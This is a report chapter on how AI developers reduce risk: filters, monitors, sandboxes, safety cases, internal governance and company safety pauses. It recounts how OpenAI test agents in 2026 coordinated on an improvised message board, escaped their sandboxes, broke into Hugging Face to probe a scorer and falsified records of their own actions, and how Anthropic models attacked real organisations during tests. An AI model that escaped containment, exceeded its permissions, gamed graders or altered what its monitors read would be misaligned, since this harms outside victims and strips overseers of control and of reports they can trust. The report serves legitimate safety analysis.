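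Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict that AI will increase the damage from a type of cybercrime tenfold and the damage stays the same, they know they were wrong. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage is much harder to test. This advantage is smaller for catastrophes, because even with a risk of 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that none will happen in ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). Analysts can still check some of the individual steps, such as how often attackers get past a safeguard.

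Drawing on earlier work by Koessler and others, Anterola and colleagues sensibly use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but don't rely on them alone to decide whether a company should release a model. In the worked example, the estimates are good enough to rule out a release without safeguards, but not to determine whether blocking 79% of attempts is enough. A cautious developer would aim to block 94%, or wait for better evidence about how often a successful attack causes that much damage.

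## How risks are reduced, and how safety is argued

Once a developer knows how much harm its safeguards must prevent, it has to build them, which can mean changing the data a model learns from, the model itself, the software around it, or who can access it. People outside the company can also prepare for the harm. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there was no settled science of developing AI safely and that the companies were improvising.

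### Training data and the model

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, such as papers on how to make a virus spread more easily. A model that never learned the details cannot reveal them, even to someone who gets past every other safeguard. But software that sorts billions of documents makes mistakes, and removing too much makes the model less useful to ordinary biologists. A user can also paste in the missing papers. Filtering does little against cyberattacks, because finding a software flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

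Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and keep to their tasks. This training stops most casual misuse, but AISI's red team found that it only slows down determined people.

Training can also reward cheating. OpenAI found that training had rewarded an agent for copying a piece of software it was supposed to recreate. Graders score a model's work during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is making more use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This helps only if the graders can distinguish an honest solution from a clever trick.

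### Filters, monitors and user checks

Many of the safeguards in a public product are outside the model. A classifier, often a smaller AI model, checks requests and answers and blocks any that look dangerous. It can work even when a user has bypassed the main model's own safeguards. But a company's security team and a criminal gang may ask the same question about the same software flaw, so a filter strict enough to stop the gang also stops the security team. An attacker can also split a project into requests that each look harmless.

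Checks on users solve part of this problem. A developer can reserve its strongest hacking tools for people whose identity and employer it has verified. Defenders can then use the tools in their work, although a criminal might steal a verified account or bribe its owner.

Safeguards for agents have to check actions as well as words. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, then blocks them or asks the user. Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A monitor that follows a whole task may detect a plan that no single action would reveal.

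This kind of monitoring depends on the model writing down what it intends. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model is easier to monitor when it states its intention to cheat. Monitoring also makes models more expensive to run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

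### Securing the weights, or publishing them

Filters, monitors and user checks run on the developer's computers, so anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run the model without them. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A METR policy for developers whose models are still behind the frontier therefore includes security measures to prevent sophisticated attackers from stealing weights and misusing them. Developers can limit which staff have access to the weights, encrypt them and restrict how much data may leave the network. These measures should stop most criminals, but a foreign intelligence service or an employee with legitimate access is much harder to stop.

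When a developer publishes a model's weights, it deliberately lets anyone download a copy. It can later take down the download page or change the licence, but it cannot find and delete the files on other people's computers, and the model runs without any connection to the developer. Even inside one company, it takes time to find every copy. After the July incident, OpenAI had reportedly shut down the whole family of research models responsible by 23 July, but then identified one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

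Open weights also have advantages. Researchers can study an open model in much more detail, a hospital can use it without sending patient data to another company, and nobody can take it away from its users. But the developer has to get the decision right before publishing, because the only safeguards that go with the weights are those built in through training, and users may be able to undo them. A cautious developer can offer the model as a closed service first and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong.

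### Isolation and staged release

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, so they run it in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from real systems. A good sandbox limits the damage whatever the model is trying to do. But agents often need to install programs or look things up, and every service that testers provide for this is a possible way out of the sandbox.

By November 2026 OpenAI had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its sandboxes. This is a sensible way to find flaws, though today's models may miss some that a more capable successor would find.

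In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first and then to more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests also led to safer behaviour in real use.

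Staged release works best when failures are common enough for a small group of users to notice and mild enough to do little damage. It cannot help if the model causes harm during testing, before release.

### Society's own defences

Some attacks will get past the developer's safeguards, so other people need defences too. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and banks can call customers back before a large transfer. Software makers can repair flaws faster, perhaps with AI's help. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen or open one.

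The quality of these defences varies greatly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, but a local library might never have noticed such an attack. OpenAI advises organisations to prepare for attackers that try many routes at once and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own. This is good advice, but it is expensive to follow.

### Defence in depth

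Because every safeguard fails somewhere, engineers use several layers, an approach called defence in depth. Suppose a harmful action has to get past a filter, a monitor and a sandbox, and each layer misses 10% of such actions. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now add a 2% chance that one cause defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator's password. The chance of failure becomes

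0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021, or about 2.1%

This is about 21 times as high, for the same reason that ice made the airliner's three sensors so much less reliable. Adding a fourth layer that misses 10% would only reduce the total to about 2.0% if the stolen password defeated that layer too. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the total to about 1.1%. A developer in this position should therefore make its layers more independent before adding another, for example by running them on separate machines with separate passwords.

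Even independent layers of safeguards can fail if a company runs enough agents. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of getting through every layer, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents does so is 63%.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, wants AI developers to have the kind of redundancy found in nuclear power plants and busy airports. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he mainly blames the industry's culture and argues that new rules alone would not be enough.

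### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox cut off from the internet. Most of the harmful activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

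The trouble had started two months earlier, during training:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission; around this time an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
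| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings down the shared service; OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain contact with one another and access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

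METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions online. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers but thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack gained them nothing.

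Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" but went along with the plan. Another paused, then continued after a fellow agent wrote "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part.

#### What OpenAI assumed

OpenAI assumed that agents without direct internet access were isolated. It had tested the sandbox, but the agents could still reach shared services, which had unknown flaws. OpenAI also expected agents with separate tasks to work separately, so it had not planned for one agent's discovery to help hundreds of others.

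OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the test, so safety depended much more on the sandbox. Its later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. When the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products, their tendency to attack computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold.

The prototype also shows the danger of managing risk mainly at release, because the public would never have used the most dangerous model in the incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to models OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

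#### What it did not monitor, and what it missed

OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents its staff used, but it did not run these monitors on the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

That claim is plausible but hard to check. OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely, and a monitor is easier to build for a known attack than for a new one. METR did not examine OpenAI's claims about its response. METR's three investigators spent six days at the company, used AI to read much of the material, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential information. METR took no payment, and it reports that none of the removals affected its conclusions except where it says so.

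The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders or monitors read. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. Monitoring is no longer an independent layer of protection if agents can alter what the monitor sees.

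More alerts alone would not have been enough, because people had already seen signs of the problem. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. The staff who investigated the June alert also knew about it, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

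#### What changed

OpenAI added stronger sandboxes, with separate controls on the network around them. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the June alert would probably have led to a pause.

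The new controls did not stop every escape. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. The company paused training of its most capable models in response. The incident was far less serious than the Hugging Face break-in, but it happened after weeks of work to prevent such escapes.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests that Anthropic described as misconfigured. The incidents went back to April. In one, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 computer systems.

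Here too, testers relied on the model being cut off from real targets, but it was not. A model in a hacking test is told to attack, so a mistake in the setup can cause a real attack even if the model roughly follows its instructions. Anthropic later halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The disclosure makes it harder to blame the July incident on one company's carelessness.

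### Engineering failure or warning shot?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for work on neural networks, sees the incidents as engineering failures. A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, left monitors off and restarted its tests before it understood what had gone wrong. Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. These are familiar mistakes, and companies know how to correct most of them.

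Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it explored what it could do.

OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". On this view, the main problem is what the models learned in training. Toner points out that developers deliberately train agents not to give up, and that a persistent agent may work around an obstacle in ways nobody wanted. OpenAI found that the prototype tried to probe its surroundings increasingly often during part of its training. Some agents also carried on after recognising that they were exceeding their task. A better sandbox would contain this behaviour but would not correct it.

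LeCun's explanation accounts well for why nobody stopped the agents, but less well for why they tried to get around their limits. If the failures were only engineering mistakes, a company could repair its sandbox and carry on. But if training also produces models that look for ways around limits, the sandbox has to improve with every new model. The September escape and OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had exceeded its permissions in internal tests, both favour the second view.

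### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It goes further than a list of safeguards, which does not show that they are good enough. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can be tested in this sandbox with less than a 0.1% chance of harming outsiders". The argument explains why the claim should be true, and the evidence supports each step. The developer has to show that the system is safe, so a critic only needs to find a weak step. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already have to argue for safety in a similar way.

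Safety cases for AI usually rest on one or more of three grounds:

- The model is unable to cause the harm. This is the simplest argument, but it can expire with the next model. Since GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, its developer can hardly argue that it is unable to hack.
- The safeguards hold. Even if the model tried to cause harm, or a user tried to misuse it, the safeguards would prevent it. The evidence comes from people and models that try to defeat them.
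- The model is unlikely to try. This requires evidence about how the model behaves and what its training rewarded. It is the hardest ground to establish, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. It also does little against misuse, where a person supplies the intention.

#### A short example

Suppose a company wants to run a hacking test with 10,000 agents. It claims there is less than a 0.1% chance that any of them will break into an outside system. These numbers are invented.

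| Ground | Evidence | Where a critic could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to escape | No agent escaped in 3,000 trial runs | The trial runs were shorter than the real ones |
| The safeguards hold | A monitor caught 99% of staged escapes in time to stop them | Staff staged only the escapes they could think of |
| The model is unlikely to try | The model kept to its task in behaviour tests | Every task in those tests had a solution |

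The 3,000 trial runs without an escape show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of an escape is below about 0.1% per run. If the chance were 0.1%, the company should expect ten escapes among 10,000 agents. Even if the monitor independently stopped 99% of them, the chance that at least one agent got out would be about 10%, which is 100 times the limit in the claim.

More trial runs would not close the gap. To meet the limit without a monitor, the chance of an escape would have to be below one in ten million per run, and the company would need about 30 million trial runs without an escape to show this. It therefore has to rely on the third ground, for which it has the weakest evidence.

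The calculation also assumes that the agents act separately. If one finds a way out and tells the others, that could lead to hundreds of escapes and might also help them avoid the monitor. A critic who knew about the July message board would probably challenge this assumption first.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make the cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

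*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese-language account of the proposal, sets out the main requirements. The documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. The company should keep records that nobody can alter. Training should stop automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, and the company should be ready to pause every affected run if a new flaw undermines the case.

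Another staff member should look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team should answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, should each be able to veto the run. After a serious incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish the results.

The dissenting report may be the most useful of these ideas. People who build a sandbox tend to test for failures they already have in mind, and someone whose job is to disagree is more likely to ask what happens if the agents cooperate. But the dissenter still works for the company, and would need enough time and access to answer that question.

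In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the proposal a big improvement on current practice but doubts that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. This seems right, because counting only successful escapes would make a run with a thousand failed attempts look as safe as a run with no attempts. Attempts are also much more common than successes and give a company an earlier warning.

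He also quotes a stricter critic, Sean Heelan, who thinks a company should train such models only if it can guarantee that they will not interfere with other people's systems. Heelan thinks OpenAI instead goes ahead with training and tries to minimise incidents. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it had a clear upper limit and the company could pay for it, but not if the damage could be unbounded. A guarantee would appeal to anyone whose systems might be interfered with as Hugging Face's were, since they get none of the benefit of the training. But no safety case could provide a literal guarantee, because even a very good sandbox could fail. A company would have to either stop this kind of training or state the probability of failure it is prepared to accept.

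By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and it had agreed to let outsiders test some of the claims that such a case would need. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The prototype from July would probably have failed the first of these checks, because OpenAI's investigation found that training had rewarded it for getting around limits.

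## Who decides inside the companies

A safety case needs someone with the power to reject it. The people who know a model best usually built it, and they may have a launch date to meet. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators deal with this problem by dividing decisions about risk among people with different interests.

### Six roles

Campos and colleagues want AI companies to have a named owner for each risk, a board that oversees senior managers' decisions about risk, and auditors who are independent enough to challenge those decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of twelve companies by SaferAI, also looks for a risk officer, protection for staff who report problems, and public disclosure. Each guards against a different failure:

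| Role | What it involves | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | A named manager answers for one risk, such as cyberattacks | Everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it |
| Risk officer | A senior person with no launch to deliver questions the owner's evidence | The owner judges their own work |
| Board | Directors review senior managers' decisions and can reverse them | Managers accept too much risk in order to beat a rival |
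| Auditor | Someone independent checks whether staff follow the rules and whether the safeguards work | A good policy exists only on paper |
| Staff who speak up | Employees can report problems anonymously and without punishment | Bad news stops at a manager who doesn't want to hear it |
| Public disclosure | The company publishes its rules, test results and reasons | Outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promises |

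OpenAI's July incident shows why it matters to have a single manager responsible for keeping test agents isolated. That manager would have been more likely to connect the message board that staff noticed in May with the outage in July.

### One release decision

Suppose a company wants to release a model on Friday. As in the earlier worked example, it has calculated that its safeguards must stop 79% of attempted cyberattacks. The risk owner reports that a filter blocked 85% of harmful requests in tests, and recommends release.

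The risk officer asks whether the testers counted single requests or whole attempts, and learns that they counted single requests. If each try is independent, an attacker who tries five wordings gets past the filter about 56% of the time. The officer recommends a delay.

The chief executive has heard that a rival will launch next week and decides to go ahead with the release, promising to add a second filter later. The board's risk committee reads both reports and reverses the decision. The company adds the second filter three weeks later. New tests, this time of whole attempts, show that the two filters together stop 82% of them, and the committee approves the release.

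An engineer then notices that customers are getting an older version of the second filter than the one tested. Her manager does not want another delay, so she reports it through the anonymous channel. The auditor confirms the error and finds that nobody was responsible for comparing the two versions. The company fixes it and publishes the test results, the method and an account of the mistake, so outside researchers can look for anything else it missed.

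Even with the same job titles, the company would probably have released the model on the first Friday if the risk officer's bonus had depended on the launch or if the board had seen only the owner's report.

Existing arrangements leave more to executives. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board may reverse it. Under the Anthropic policy that SaferAI studied, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decisions and shared them with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

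### What a safety framework contains

Companies describe these roles in their safety frameworks, along with the risks they track and the safeguards they plan to use. OpenAI has both a *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its own approach to severe risks, and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for each of these except manipulation. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model deceives people only in narrow situations, after heavy prompting. In the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control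 tiers exploratory.

Under the central rule, if a model's residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not release it until it has added safeguards that reduce the risk enough. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it has to record why, and which foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. For example, if a model could not use the internet when OpenAI assessed it, giving it internet access later might be a reason to repeat the assessment.

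Other sections cover security, incidents, reports on each model and changes to the framework. OpenAI must review the framework at least once a year and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days. It "may" consult outside experts, but the framework does not require it to.

### SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks

SaferAI's researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They grouped the criteria into four dimensions of equal weight: finding risks, analysing them against a limit, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% on one it partly addresses, and 100% on one it fulfils to the highest standard. A definite commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

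One researcher initially assessed three dimensions and another assessed governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for every score, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can challenge individual judgements.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
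| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
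| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row shows that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. This weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical, though a promise that suits one company may not suit another. Some of the best scores also came from companies with less advanced models, which may find ambitious promises easier to make because they are less likely to have to act on them.

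#### Identification, analysis and treatment

Most companies tracked two to four kinds of risk and rarely explained why they left others out. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Only xAI published a risk model, which describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company published probabilities for its risk models.

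The highest score for analysis and evaluation was 39%, the lowest top score of any category. No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. None had a proper numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a limit on how often attempts to bypass them may succeed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the best score, 50%, for promises to stop development when safeguards are inadequate. xAI promised that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances.

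The scores for treatment varied most on security. Amazon got 74% for almost three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses, while xAI and Naver scored zero. Companies did much worse on safeguards against loss of control, with a median of 6%. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Such a promise matters in cases like METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions.

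#### Governance

Governance had both the highest ceiling, at 75%, and the largest gap between the ceiling and the median. SaferAI's researchers suggest that this is because risk officers and board committees already exist in other industries, so AI companies can copy them. Numerical risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that nobody has developed yet. The scores for the roles described above were very uneven:

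| Role | Highest score | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Microsoft, 75% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight companies at 0% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine companies at 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 0%, including OpenAI |
| Outside audit | G42, 90% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI at 10% |
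| Staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42, 90% | OpenAI at 25% |
| Public reporting of risks | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, 75% | Google DeepMind at 25% |

Even some of the high scores are open to doubt. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, so it is unclear whether the officer is there to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who does both would be reviewing their own decisions. Anthropic also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that staff had tested a filter on schedule without checking whether the filter worked.

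Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to release a model, but seven scored 10% or less for giving anyone the job of challenging management.

#### What the scores can and cannot show

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, although it promised in its framework to share test results. A company could also have careful internal procedures that it never published. The scores also don't measure how good a process is, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high.

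SaferAI also wrote the benchmark. Its criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of that paper's authors also worked on the study. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It describes the benchmark as aspirational, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company does 18% of what is necessary.

The ranking depends heavily on the governance dimension. Without it, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall to 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23%. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, partly because it counted evidence beyond the frameworks. The gaps that nearly all the companies share are therefore more informative than small differences between their totals. Anthropic's 34% is also out of date, because it applies to a May 2025 policy that the company has since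 replaced.

### Promises that change

A company can usually rewrite its own framework. The SaferAI study compared old and new versions from xAI and Google DeepMind and found that both companies had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. By August it had dropped the first promise and changed the second to say that it "may" notify law enforcement. An earlier draft had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework left them out.

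Google DeepMind had named three internal councils with a role in its decisions, then replaced them with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of competitors' models. These changes may not have affected how either company worked, but outsiders can't ask whether the right person made a decision if they don't know who was supposed to make it.

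### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set stricter safeguards for each higher level of AI capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

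The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old approach had partly worked, saying it had pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

However, the thresholds had proved much harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available by the time they finished. If Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it had little chance of persuading rivals and governments to act.

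Anthropic also pointed out that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

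Competition was another reason. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Firstpost reports in *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* that the company gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

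#### What replaced it

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic thinks every developer should have to argue convincingly that even a well-funded group could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

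Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate AI research, companies will probably need controls that even the chief executive cannot bypass. Its own plan includes recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for signs of trouble. These records might show that a chief executive had broken a rule, but they would not prevent the violation.

Anthropic also promised to publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and publish reports on its models' overall risk every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances. Anthropic made some other commitments that apply only if its competitors do the same.

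#### The critics

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that safety promises from any AI company are worthless. If Anthropic could not keep such a promise, they had little reason to expect it of a rival that cared less about safety.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, answers that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had even warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily have thought the policy was binding.

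This is a reasonable defence against the charge of cheating, but it supports the critics' larger point. If Anthropic could always withdraw the pledge, people who relied on it were relying on the company's future judgement. The argument about competition is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one, since a two-week delay is unlikely to let careless rivals take over. To its credit, Anthropic explained the change in detail, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their own changes. It then revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

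### The pauses of 2026

Within months of that change, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work for safety reasons.

| Company | What it stopped | What triggered the decision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold |
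| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests, and some higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three real organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model had reached the internet without permission |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests |

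The companies made these decisions themselves. It is harder to say whether their written rules required them to.

#### OpenAI in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions the company imposed after the Hugging Face incident. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. The two-week pause gave staff time to strengthen the research environment and extend monitoring. OpenAI held back its largest run while it studied smaller ones for evidence that the models would behave well, and restarted it on 28 August. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

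The announcement does not name the person or committee that made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership has the final say. OpenAI also promises in the framework to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold, but on 7 August it had concluded only that Astra might have reached that level, and it allowed work to continue where the new controls were in place. It did not present the pause as a requirement of the framework.

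OpenAI later described the pause as an example of a broader commitment to slow or stop work that would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". The company decides what is unacceptable, so outsiders have little to check. OpenAI also admitted in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, which it planned to revise.

#### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its pledge to pause. This shows that a company can stop without a formal promise, at least for a few weeks and for part of its work. The pledge might not have applied anyway, because it concerned models whose abilities had outgrown the company's safeguards, and Anthropic blamed the break-ins on badly configured tests. Anthropic's plan in version 3.4 for AI systems that might carry out sabotage calls for reports on their abilities, their behaviour and the company's monitoring,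 but not for a pause.

#### OpenAI in September

Reports disagree about when the September escape happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but the Press Trust of India, reporting OpenAI's account, gives the 20th. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to the 20th. The date matters because it would show whether OpenAI paused training at once or waited more than two weeks.

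The pause was useful. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. The company fixed these before it resumed training. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

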